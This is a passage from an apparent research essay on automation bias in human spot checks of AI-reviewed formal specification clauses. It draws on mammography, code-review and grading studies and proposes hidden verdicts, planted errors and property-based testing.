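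The eye-tracking data do suggest that the AI played a role. On the cancers it had missed, readers looked at 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and spent 0.54 seconds on each instead of 0.56. These differences are small, but Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors (the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers).

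### A message instead of a mark

A mark on an image draws the eye, so people may miss an unmarked tumour because they are looking elsewhere. An AI reviewer's verdict on a clause is different because it usually appears beside the text. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a similar arrangement at the University of Warwick by replacing the marks with a message next to the mammogram.

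The 152 participants were not medical experts. After some training, each judged 300 images, of which 30 contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. The software flagged 20 of these cancers and missed the other 10. It also flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images.

Each participant took part in one of four experiments. In two, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer, and it read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In the other two, every image had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" if the software had cleared the image.

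Overall, people missed a larger share of the cancers that the software had missed than of those it had flagged. The gap was wider, and people missed more cancers in total, when the software marked every image as either suspicious or clear than when it marked only the suspicious ones. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to do more harm than silence. An interface that stamps "approved" on every accepted clause is like the version that marked every image, while one that highlights only doubtful clauses is like the version that marked only suspicious images.

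The experiments measured how often people overlooked cancers, but none had a condition without software. Part of the gap must come from the help that correct announcements gave, but we can't tell how much. In the experiment where "Cancer Likely" appeared on some images, the pattern was reversed, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They cite earlier laboratory studies, some by Kunar's group, that did include a condition without software. In those studies, people missed more cancers when the software's marks failed to show where the cancer was than when they had no software.

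Patterson and Kunar also separated two possible causes of a miss, which are how well people can tell a cancer from healthy tissue and how much evidence they want before they report one. The software's verdict had no clear overall effect on people's ability to tell the difference, but it had a large effect on how much evidence they wanted. They were less willing to report a cancer that the software had not flagged.

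The same could easily happen with a clause. A reader might notice that a precondition looks slightly odd, see that the AI reviewer accepted it, and decide it is probably fine.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

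| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad advice may not account for all of the 37- to 60-point gaps between the two columns, which cover different mammograms. Some of the gap in each row may reflect the help radiologists got from correct suggestions, or harder cases among the 12. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists follow wrong advice, but not how well they would have done without any, because they always had a suggestion in front of them.

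Experience helped more in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine radiologists reacted when an AI marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The three least experienced readers were certain the vessel was normal in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced gave that rating 19 times both with and without it.

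Afterwards, many of the readers said they trusted the software's makers to have tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. That trust would make them more likely to overlook whatever it did miss, but the study mainly tested false alarms. Long experience didn't prevent such oversights among Taib's readers.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. A team that replaces the AI's approval with a senior colleague's may therefore have the same problem.

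Training people about AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

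### Reviewing code

Code review resembles checking a specification more than mammography does, because the reviewer compares a formal text with what it should do. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review them. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4).

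ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers who worked alone.

Unaided reviewers caught half of all the problems. If the developers had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of what it missed, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they seem to have caught only about one in seven of the problems it missed (about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. But it suggests that the developers overlooked a good deal, and their behaviour is consistent with this. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments on average and mostly looked at the lines it had pointed to. Across 24 reviews of each kind, the unaided reviewers commented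 on 484 different lines and the aided ones on 371.

The aided developers reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor. They were no more or less confident in their reviews, so a team couldn't have found out that they were overlooking problems by asking how sure they were.

The experiment was small, and its regression does not rule out that ChatGPT's review roughly halved or doubled the odds that a developer would find a given problem. About 70% of the planted problems were about how easy the code was to maintain, such as duplicated code, and only the rest resembled a wrong clause. Current models find far more problems than GPT-4 did, which leaves fewer for people to overlook, but the team relies on its human readers to catch the ones that remain.

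Gommers and colleagues saw a similar pattern in radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves time if the AI is right, but unflagged areas get less attention.

### Grades and extracted data

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others read that an AI system had. The score was always wrong, as the student had earned 8 points in the harsh version and only 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right score was easy to work out.

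This experiment measured whether people accept a wrong suggestion. In the harsh version, teachers' own marks ended up 22% further from the fair one when the score came from the AI. (That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The plain averages, 1.58 and 1.38 points from the fair mark, differ by 14%.)

In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. This version is more like a wrongly accepted clause, because the machine was too lenient, so the result is some evidence against the idea that people are especially trusting of an AI's approval.

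But teachers in both groups were poor at correcting lenient scores. Their marks were still about 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, although the original score was only 3 points off. People may be drawn towards any earlier verdict, whoever gave it. No group marked the work without seeing a score first, so the experiment couldn't measure how strong this effect was.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) studied a more tedious kind of checking in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked whether an AI had extracted the right numbers. Participants could accept each number or flag it as wrong, so the study again tested whether people accept wrong suggestions.

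When people had to type in the correct value for each number they flagged, they flagged fewer numbers and accepted more wrong ones. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor early experience of the AI being right or wrong made a meaningful difference. The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than people who favoured automation.

The effect of extra work matters for specifications because reporting a wrong clause can take much more effort than typing a number. AuXSpec requires a test case and a corrected file for every reported error. This makes the reports more trustworthy, but it may also lead a tired reader to let a doubtful clause pass.

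### When people distrust the machine

Some evidence points the other way. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied screening in which a second radiologist sees the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The researchers chose at random whether the first reader was an AI system or a radiologist, and whether the second radiologist knew which it was.

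Among first reads that were equally right or wrong, the second radiologist had about twice the odds of a correct final decision if the first reader was the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Radiologists also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew who or what the first reader was (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

This is evidence that the radiologists did not trust AI blindly, but it is mostly about false alarms, not missed errors. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to how quickly the radiologists dismissed false alarms. The paper's combined counts for AI and human first readers show that missed cancers were harder to correct.

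| First reader's mistake | Corrected by the second reader | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 193 (49%) | 201 |
| Missed cancer | 20 (38%) | 32 |

The published counts don't separate errors the AI missed from errors people missed, so they don't show which kind the second readers were more likely to overlook.

Distrust also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, though they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms.

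Programmers also look longer at code if they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, showed 32 software practitioners code written by people, with some passages labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for one complex 25-line passage. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they didn't read the labelled code more closely.

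Khojah's team did not measure how many errors people found, so the experiment tested neither of the two mistakes. The label also showed who had written the code, not whether anyone had approved it. An accepted clause has been written by one AI and approved by another. Knowing that an AI wrote it could make a reader more careful, while knowing that another AI checked it could make the same reader less careful.

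The strongest argument for AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women that Sánchez reviews. In that trial, the AI's help outweighed any harm from automation bias. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. It also had higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and cut the reading workload by 44%.

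This doesn't settle whether people miss more errors in clauses that an AI reviewer has accepted. An AI system helps radiologists by pointing out cancers they would have missed, and an AI reviewer can help readers of a specification in the same way by flagging wrong clauses. But readers get no such help with the wrong clauses it accepted, and its approval can still make them more likely to miss those errors.

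### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It appears in laboratory searches for simple shapes, and Patterson and Kunar cite a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that found it among expert mammogram readers at work. Fewer than 1 in 100 screening mammograms show cancer, and by one estimate readers miss 20% to 40% of cancers on the first look.

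According to Wolfe and Van Wert, when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they say they have found something.

AI review creates these conditions by removing many of the errors. In the running example, 40% of the flagged clauses are wrong but only 3% of the accepted ones. Someone who reads 100 accepted clauses will encounter about three errors, separated by long stretches of correct clauses. If a better drafting model and reviewer lowered the rate to 0.3%, that person would usually encounter none.

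Readers are partly right to want more evidence before they call an accepted clause wrong. Suppose a reader notices an oddity that is ten times as common in wrong clauses as in right ones. Among the flagged clauses, the odds of an error start at 40 to 60, and multiplying them by ten gives an 87% chance that the clause is wrong. Among the accepted clauses, the odds start at 27 to 873, so the same oddity gives only a 24% chance.

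A reader who rejects any clause that is more likely wrong than right would reject the flagged clause and pass the accepted one. This keeps the total number of mistaken verdicts low, but it also lowers the reader's sensitivity to errors among accepted clauses. The team's upper limit depends on that sensitivity. Knowing that accepted clauses are usually right is enough to lower it, even if the reader isn't lazy and doesn't trust machines too much.

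The effects of rarity and approval are therefore hard to separate in practice, because an approval is accurate evidence that errors are rare. Some of the experiments do separate them. Two thirds of the cases in Taib's final set contained a cancer, so rarity can't explain why readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. In the Warwick experiments, one image in ten had a cancer. Both effects may apply to accepted clauses, but nobody has measured them together.

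### From mammograms to clauses

People probably overlook fewer errors in clauses than in mammograms. A radiologist has to search a whole image and may never look properly at an unmarked area. In a spot check, the team has already chosen the clause, so the reader will at least read it. Mammogram readers in Taib's study typically took 25 to 34 seconds per case, while a clause may get several minutes. A reader can also prove that a clause is wrong by finding an input that it treats incorrectly, whereas a radiologist has to wait for further tests.

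Omissions, such as the missing input limits in AuXSpec's sample, are an exception. Like an unmarked tumour, a missing limit has nothing to draw attention to it, so the reader has to search for it. If the AI reviewer has reported that the precondition is complete, people are more likely to cut this search short than any other.

AI reviewers also tend to give reasons. A written argument that a clause matches the intent could lead the reader to repeat the misreading that caused the error. This is speculation, because the mammography experiments used only marks, messages and ratings.

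The earlier audits of accepted specifications do little to answer this question. AuXSpec's reviewer read only files that the AI judges had already passed, and no second group read the same files without knowing about the approval. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, people did not see the AI judges' grades, so at least the individual grades can't have influenced them. To measure the effect, a team would have to give readers wrong clauses that an AI reviewer had accepted and tell only some of the readers about the approval.

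The effect could be larger for a general-purpose AI assistant's safety specification, where the intent is vague and a reader can rarely prove that a clause is wrong. Goulas and colleagues found that humanities teachers deferred most clearly to harsh AI scores, and suggest that people rely more on a machine when the criteria are ambiguous. But the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain, and grading a school exercise is very different from judging a rule for an AI system.

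Taib's figures can at least illustrate how much it would matter if people missed more errors after an AI reviewer's approval. In the running example, 27 of the 900 accepted clauses are wrong, and the team reads 100 of the 900, chosen at random.

| Readers' sensitivity | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 4% | 2.95% |
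| 71% (Taib's readers alone) | 2.1 | 11% | 4.2% |
| 39% (with an AI that missed the cancer) | 1.2 | 30% | 7.6% |

A team might measure its readers' sensitivity as 71% on clauses without an AI verdict, then show them the verdicts during the real check. It would claim a limit of 4.2%, but the correct limit would be 7.6% if approval affected its readers as much as it seems to have affected Taib's. The team can avoid guessing at the difference by testing its readers under the same conditions as the real check, with the same verdicts shown and errors about as rare.

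## How should a spot check be run to keep the human judgement independent?

Readers should answer before they learn what the AI reviewer decided, and support their answer with a concrete case that someone else can rerun. Planted errors can then show how many wrong clauses the readers miss. Researchers have tested several of these measures separately, on mammograms, text patterns and small programs, but nobody has tested them together on formal clauses.

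### Hiding the AI verdict

An approval can't make readers search less carefully or demand more evidence before objecting if they haven't seen it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had twenty people without medical training search mammograms for cancer, with software's marks shown in one of two ways. Each person judged 1,000 images under each arrangement, and one image in ten contained a cancer. In one arrangement, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, people answered first, then saw the image again with any marks and answered a second time. Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when the marks were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms.

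The improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong spot. Answering first made no reliable difference when the software left a cancer unmarked, which is the closest match to an AI reviewer accepting a wrong clause. When the software marked the cancer correctly, people who answered first missed more cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their original answer.

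Even the improvement may not reflect better searching. Participants said only whether there was a cancer, not where it was. Someone who saw nothing, then noticed a misplaced mark and switched to "cancer", got credit for a cancer they hadn't found. Kunar thinks trust in the marks is the more likely explanation, because people spent only about half a second on the second look.

A better reason to hide the verdict is that the team needs to know what share of errors its readers catch, and that share may drop sharply for errors an AI has missed. If readers never see an approval, the team doesn't have to work out how much approvals affect them.

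Removing the label from the screen doesn't hide the AI reviewer's verdict from a reader who knows that all 100 clauses in the set were accepted. In the running example, the team can instead shuffle the 100 flagged clauses together with 100 accepted ones. About 43 of these 200 clauses are wrong. Suppose again that a reader notices an oddity that is ten times as common in wrong clauses as in right ones. A reader of the shuffled set would put the chance of an error at 73%, while a reader who knew that the clause was accepted would put it at 24%. Readers of the shuffled set will therefore raise more false alarms about accepted clauses, but a false alarm only leads to a further check, while a missed error stays in the specification.

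Once a reader's answer is locked, the software can show the AI reviewer's objection to a flagged clause, since the objection may point to something the reader overlooked. An approval gives no such hint and could lead the reader to drop a correct objection. The objections should appear automatically. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the marks, they looked on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, though they also raised fewer false alarms. If a reader still disagrees with the AI's objection, a second person can decide.

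One possible drawback is that people who expect help later search less carefully at first. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image if they knew marks would follow. Readers of clauses should therefore not count on the AI reviewer to catch what they miss.

### Warning readers that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add but unreliable. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, gave 40 people without medical training one of two messages before a similar search task. One group read, in bold red type, that the marks were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly, and the other read that the marks greatly help people find cancers. The choice of message made no difference.

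In the next experiment, one group received a stronger warning about the marks and was told to ignore them, while the other received stronger praise for the marks and was told to use them. The warned group raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer targets when a mark was in the wrong place, and still benefited from correct marks.

Half of the images in these two experiments contained something to find. When Kunar and Watson lowered the share to 10%, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. That is discouraging for spot checks of accepted clauses, where errors are even rarer. The design also can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from the warning, how much from the instruction, and how much from encouraging the other group to rely on the marks.

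If the team hides the AI reviewer's verdicts, readers don't have to try to ignore them. The team could still tell readers which errors this AI reviewer has overlooked before, such as missing input limits. Nobody has tested such a specific warning on clauses, and it might draw attention away from other errors.

### Planting known errors

A team can also mix deliberately wrong clauses into the readers' queue. The share of these that readers find estimates their sensitivity during the real check rather than in a separate test.

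Planted errors may also keep readers alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the running example, a random sample of 100 accepted clauses contains about three errors. Adding 20 clauses with planted errors brings the total to about 23 wrong clauses out of 120, or 19%.

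If the readers find 14 of those 20, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. After the correction for missed errors, the upper limit from 100 clean checks is between 3.5% and 6.1%. This takes 20 extra readings, plus the work of preparing the errors and making sure none end up in the real specification.

Planted errors need to survive the same automatic checks as the clauses around them, and Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, show that this is possible. They prepared 12 small programming tasks, each in a sound version and a defective one, with a specification and a machine-checked proof. The defects were of four kinds:

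- The postcondition was too weak.
- A proof rule assumed a result that nobody had justified.
- The proof described different code from the actual program.
- The formal rules of the programming language were wrong.

All 24 versions passed formal verification. An AI auditor that was not told which versions were defective found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. Its runs on the other two defective versions stopped with capacity errors before producing a report, and a single retry of each found the defect. Even with the retries counted, finding 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 76%.

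The study doesn't show how many of these defects people would find. One expert spent about five minutes reviewing each pair beforehand to confirm that the defects were real, but knew which version was supposed to be faulty.

Zhai and colleagues point out that their defects were artificial and that they chose tasks small enough for someone to inspect. Artificial errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A team can plant only errors it has thought of, and readers from the same team are likely to think of them too. A planted error is usually a small change to a correct clause, so it may clash with a comment or a neighbouring clause. A natural error may come from a misunderstanding that affects the clause, its comment and its test cases alike. The AI reviewer has also already removed many of the obvious natural errors from the accepted clauses. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's hardware benchmark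 missed three times as many real bugs as artificial ones.

If readers find 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural ones, the team will report a limit of 3.7% after 100 clean checks when it should report 4.9%. The team can reduce this gap by planting only errors that the AI reviewer accepts. Better still, it can plant wrong clauses that the same drafting model wrote in earlier specifications, especially those that a reader missed and a later proof attempt exposed. Planting errors that earlier readers caught easily would make the test too easy again.

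### Judging cases instead of formulas

None of these measures helps a reader who misunderstands the notation. PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues tested on text patterns, avoids this problem by having people judge concrete cases on which several formal versions of a request differ. Each judgement counts for or against every remaining version, not just the two that the software was comparing.

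In one run, the user wanted a pattern for Unix file paths and the model proposed four candidates. The user accepted "/a/a", "../a/" and "/a" and rejected "//". Three of the candidates disagreed with at least two of these judgements, so the tool dropped them and kept the fourth. The tool requires two disagreements before dropping a candidate because people make mistakes. In pilot studies with a threshold of one, many participants eliminated every candidate.

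The method also helped with access-control policies, which are rules about who may read or change what. On three such problems, 40% to 46% of people who read the candidate policies chose correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who judged example requests. The improvement was clear on one problem, less certain on another, and could be due to chance on the third.

In temporal logic, novices with the tool got 56% right, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write formulas themselves, which is harder than judging examples, and most of the novices' lead came from one of the three problems. Experience with the notation did not prevent mistakes in the text-pattern study either. Of the 50 people who chose from a list of patterns, 13 used such patterns regularly, and none of them solved both of the hardest problems.

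A spot check usually starts with one clause, so the team has to create alternative versions to compare it with. Another model could translate the same sentence, or software could make small changes to the clause based on known human mistakes. For the clause "the list is sorted", one alternative might require a strictly increasing list and another might check only the list's length. The reader would then say whether 10, 20, 20 is a valid input, and whether 3, 2 is. The reader can answer both questions without using formal logic or seeing the AI reviewer's verdict.

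Prasad and colleagues suggest that once a single version is left, the tool can keep producing cases that this version accepts and cases that it rejects. The reader may then find an error that all the versions shared, but only if one of the cases happens to expose it.

PICK adds the work of judging cases, and it needs a notation in which software can always find where two formulas differ. Text patterns and temporal logic meet this requirement, but a Lean specification can contain arithmetic for which no such procedure exists. Software can still search for cases that distinguish two Lean specifications, but it is not guaranteed to find them.

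### Testing a specification with random cases

Property-based testing is a way to run that search. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) describes how people write down a property that the software should have, and a program checks it against many automatically generated inputs. Normally this tests a program against a trusted specification. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) explains how to test the specification instead, starting each test from an input and its intended answer.

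| Check | What has to hold | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | The precondition accepts the input | Precondition too strict, or a bad test case |
| Soundness | The postcondition accepts the intended answer | Postcondition too strict |
| Uniqueness | The postcondition rejects every other answer | Postcondition too weak |

The software can't try every other answer, and random ones are rarely close enough to the intended answer to be informative. So it makes small changes to the intended answer, such as adding 1 to a number or an extra element to a list.

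This method flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, two published collections of Lean problems, or about 10% overall. People had written and vetted these specifications as reference answers. Most of the 31 faults were postconditions that were too weak, and one was a bug in a reference program. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the 13 faults in VERINA took nine minutes of testing on a laptop. Comparing specifications with Aristotle, an AI prover, raised the VERINA total to 16 but took about eight hours.

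Testing was less effective on specifications that an AI judge had already approved. The judge approved seven specifications from the team's own system that were wrong or too strict, and testing caught two of them. The five it missed were all stricter than the intent required. Testing misses an overly strict clause when all the available test cases satisfy it.

The three checks also miss preconditions that are too loose, because none of them uses an invalid input. All ten faulty specifications in AuXSpec's sample lacked an input limit, so they would all have passed. A team should add a fourth check that the precondition rejects an invalid input. The uniqueness check has to change for tasks with several right answers, such as splitting a list into small and large numbers in any order.

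A model can write the test cases, but a person has to confirm the intended answers. If the model misunderstood the task, its test cases may repeat the error in its specification.

### Evidence for every verdict

A reader who calls a clause wrong should supply a case that the clause handles wrongly, as AuXSpec's readers did. This filters out most false alarms, and a second person can quickly rerun the case. But if marking a clause "correct" takes only a click, tired readers have a reason to choose that instead, just as people flagged fewer wrong numbers when they had to type in the right ones. A verdict of "correct" should therefore require some work too.

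No single case can prove that a clause is right, and a few cases that fit it are weak evidence. The best support is a record of serious, unsuccessful attempts to find a counterexample. The reader could write down an ordinary case, a case at the edge of what the intent allows and a near miss that the clause should reject. They would state the expected result of each before the software runs the clause. An explanation written afterwards is less convincing, because people can usually find a reason why an unexpected result makes sense.

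Software can check whether those cases were demanding enough. *SpecSyn* (2026), a method for generating specifications, measures a specification's strength by altering the program's behaviour and testing whether the specification can distinguish the altered versions. A team could similarly alter the clause. If ≤ becomes < in the sorting clause, the list 10, 20, 30 gives the same result under both versions, so it can't show whether ≤ was the right symbol, but the list 10, 20, 20 gives different results. If none of a reader's cases gives different results under the two versions, the reader needs another case.

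This makes each check slower, and some readers will still be undecided at the end. PICK offers "unsure" as an answer, which is better than pushing people towards approval. When the team calculates its upper limit, it should count an unsure verdict as an error until somebody settles it.

Readers can also write cases for a clause about a general-purpose AI assistant, for example by describing a request and deciding whether a given reply is acceptable. But software can't exactly run a clause written in ordinary language, and two people may disagree about whether it permits the reply. The record of such a case shows how readers interpreted the clause and gives others something specific to dispute, but it can't settle the verdict as a rerun can.

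### One clause from start to finish

One of the faulty VERINA specifications that Feng describes is for a search task. Given a sorted list of whole numbers and a value, the program must return the last position of the value, or −1 if it is absent. Positions start at zero. The postcondition has two clauses:

- If the answer is 0 or more, the entry at that position equals the value and no later entry does.
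- If the answer is −1, no entry equals the value.

People wrote this specification, but suppose a drafting model wrote it and an AI reviewer accepted it. Its first clause then comes up for a spot check.

1. The software puts the clause into a shuffled queue of flagged, accepted and planted clauses. The reader sees the intent and the whole postcondition, but no verdict.
2. The reader writes a few inputs and their right answers from the intent alone, including an empty list and a value that is absent.
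3. The software adds answers that differ slightly from the right ones, along with a position beyond the end of the list. The reader rules on each.
4. The software runs the postcondition on every case and compares the results with the reader's rulings.

| List | Value | Answer | Reader's ruling | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | 2 | Right | Accepts |
| 10, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | 1 | Wrong | Rejects |
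| 10, 20 | 15 | −1 | Right | Accepts |
| 10, 20 | 20 | −1 | Wrong | Rejects |
| Empty | 0 | −1 | Right | Accepts |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | Wrong | **Accepts** |
| 10, 20 | 0 | 7 | Wrong | **Accepts** |
| Empty | 0 | −2 | Wrong | **Accepts** |

The postcondition accepts three wrong answers. Two of them, 0 and 7, are positions that don't exist in the list. When Lean looks up an entry outside a list of whole numbers in this way, it returns 0, which here is also the value the program is searching for. Either case is enough to show that the first clause is wrong. A reader could easily miss this and approve the formula, because it looks like an accurate translation of the task.

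The answer −2 gets through for a different reason: neither clause covers numbers below −1. The reader records this omission under the separate item for completeness. The second clause passed its tests, accepting −1 when the value was absent and rejecting −1 when it was present, and the reader files these cases as evidence for a verdict of "correct".

The reader locks the verdicts, and a second person reruns the failed cases. The AI reviewer's approval is never shown. Feng repairs the specification by requiring the answer to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list. The postcondition then rejects all three wrong answers it had accepted and matches the reader's verdicts on every case in the table.

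## How is a fixed budget divided, and what follows when a check finds an error?

The team in the running example can use 180 of its 200 checks on real clauses and 20 on planted errors. It will find an average of 26 of the 67 wrong clauses and get a rough estimate of how many are left. If it then rewrites clauses that nobody has read, it needs a new random sample before it can claim anything about the result.

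### A complete plan

The team draws 80 of the 100 flagged clauses at random and 100 accepted clauses, using Neyman allocation to divide the accepted ones into 27 input constraints and 73 others. It shuffles all 180 clauses with the planted errors and hides the AI reviewer's verdicts. Suppose the readers recognise 70% of wrong clauses in every group and never reject a right one.

| Clauses | Available | Read | Wrong among those read | Found on average | Each error found counts as |
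|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 32 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Accepted input constraints | 100 | 27 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.70 |
| Other accepted clauses | 800 | 73 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 10.96 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 | not counted |

If the team used the last 20 checks on the remaining flagged clauses, it would find five or six more errors, but it would then have no measure of what its readers miss.

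A typical result is 22 errors among the flagged clauses, 3 among the input constraints, 1 among the others and 14 of the planted errors. The estimated total is then

(22 × 1.25 + 3 × 3.70 + 1 × 10.96) / 0.7 = 71

After correcting the 26 wrong clauses it found, the team would expect about 45 more to remain. The true number is 41 on average, and about 11 of those are clauses that somebody read and passed.

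The estimated total is typically off by about 19. Most of that comes from the 73 other clauses, where each error the readers find adds 16 to the estimate. They will find no errors there about 45% of the time, which would lower the estimate from 71 to 55. Finding two would raise it to 86.

The readers' sensitivity is also uncertain. They found 14 of the 20 planted errors, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 46% to 88%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval given earlier. Readers with 46% sensitivity would find 14 or more of the planted errors 2.5% of the time, and readers with 88% sensitivity would find 14 or fewer equally rarely. With the same 26 findings, the estimated total would be 108 if sensitivity were 46% and 56 if it were 88%.

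### Only fixing errors, or signing off

A team that only wants to fix errors can read all 100 flagged clauses and all 100 accepted input constraints, without planting errors or sampling the safer clauses. Those 200 clauses contain 55 errors, and the team would find 38 or 39 of them. If the team doesn't know that input constraints are risky, it would do better to have a second person read the flagged clauses than to use the last 100 checks on random accepted clauses. The second reader would find about 8 errors that the first missed, if the two miss errors independently, while the random checks would find about 2.

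The complete plan is a poor basis for signing off. Finding 3 errors among the 27 input constraints and 1 among the 73 other clauses gives a 95% upper limit of 82 wrong accepted clauses, even if readers catch every error. If they catch 70% of errors, the limit is 117, and if they catch 46%, it is about 180.

A team that must sign off should first send all the flagged clauses back for redrafting. It can then draw 180 clauses at random from the revised 1,000 and add 20 planted errors. If the readers find nothing wrong in the 180, the upper limit on wrong clauses in the 1,000 is 14 if readers catch every error, 20 if they catch 70% and 31 if they catch 46%. Planting 40 errors and reading 160 real clauses would give almost the same limit in the most cautious case (32 instead of 31), because measuring the readers' sensitivity more precisely offsets the smaller sample. Clauses that a hazard analysis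 marks as critical still need a full reading, and those checks come out of the same budget.

The specification in the running example would almost certainly fail, because 27 errors remain in the accepted clauses and the 180 checks would have at most a 3% chance of finding none of them.

### Searching for the same fault

An error in a random sample can also point to similar errors in clauses outside it. In the worked example of a spot check, the postcondition let a program return a position beyond the end of the list. The team should now check whether every clause that looks up a list entry limits the position. Software can list those clauses, and an AI model may do better with this narrow question than it did with a general review.

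In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) turned one such discovery into a check for a whole library. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. One formula concerns the zeros of a function, listed in order of increasing absolute value. The drafting model had instead written "increasing real part", an order that no list of all the zeros can satisfy. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. AI judges accepted the statement, and Lean accepted its proof.

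The new check replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, so the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

Errors often come in groups. The 100 faulty statements that Mei and Douglas recovered from their project's correction log fall into 65 clusters. Errors found by a targeted search are counted once each, separately from the random sample, as are errors in other clauses picked on suspicion.

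### Repair at the source

Correcting the clause is enough if the error was an isolated slip. If the error came from a prompt, a template or a shared definition, the drafting model will probably repeat it. A better drafting step can prevent a class of errors, as AuXSpec's separate step for copying out input constraints seems to have done.

Sometimes the drafting model translated the source correctly, but the source was wrong. Mei and Douglas reviewed flagged items in Zhang and colleagues' dataset of Lean statements. They found defects in 61 items labeled "correct", and in 43 of those the fault was in the English original.

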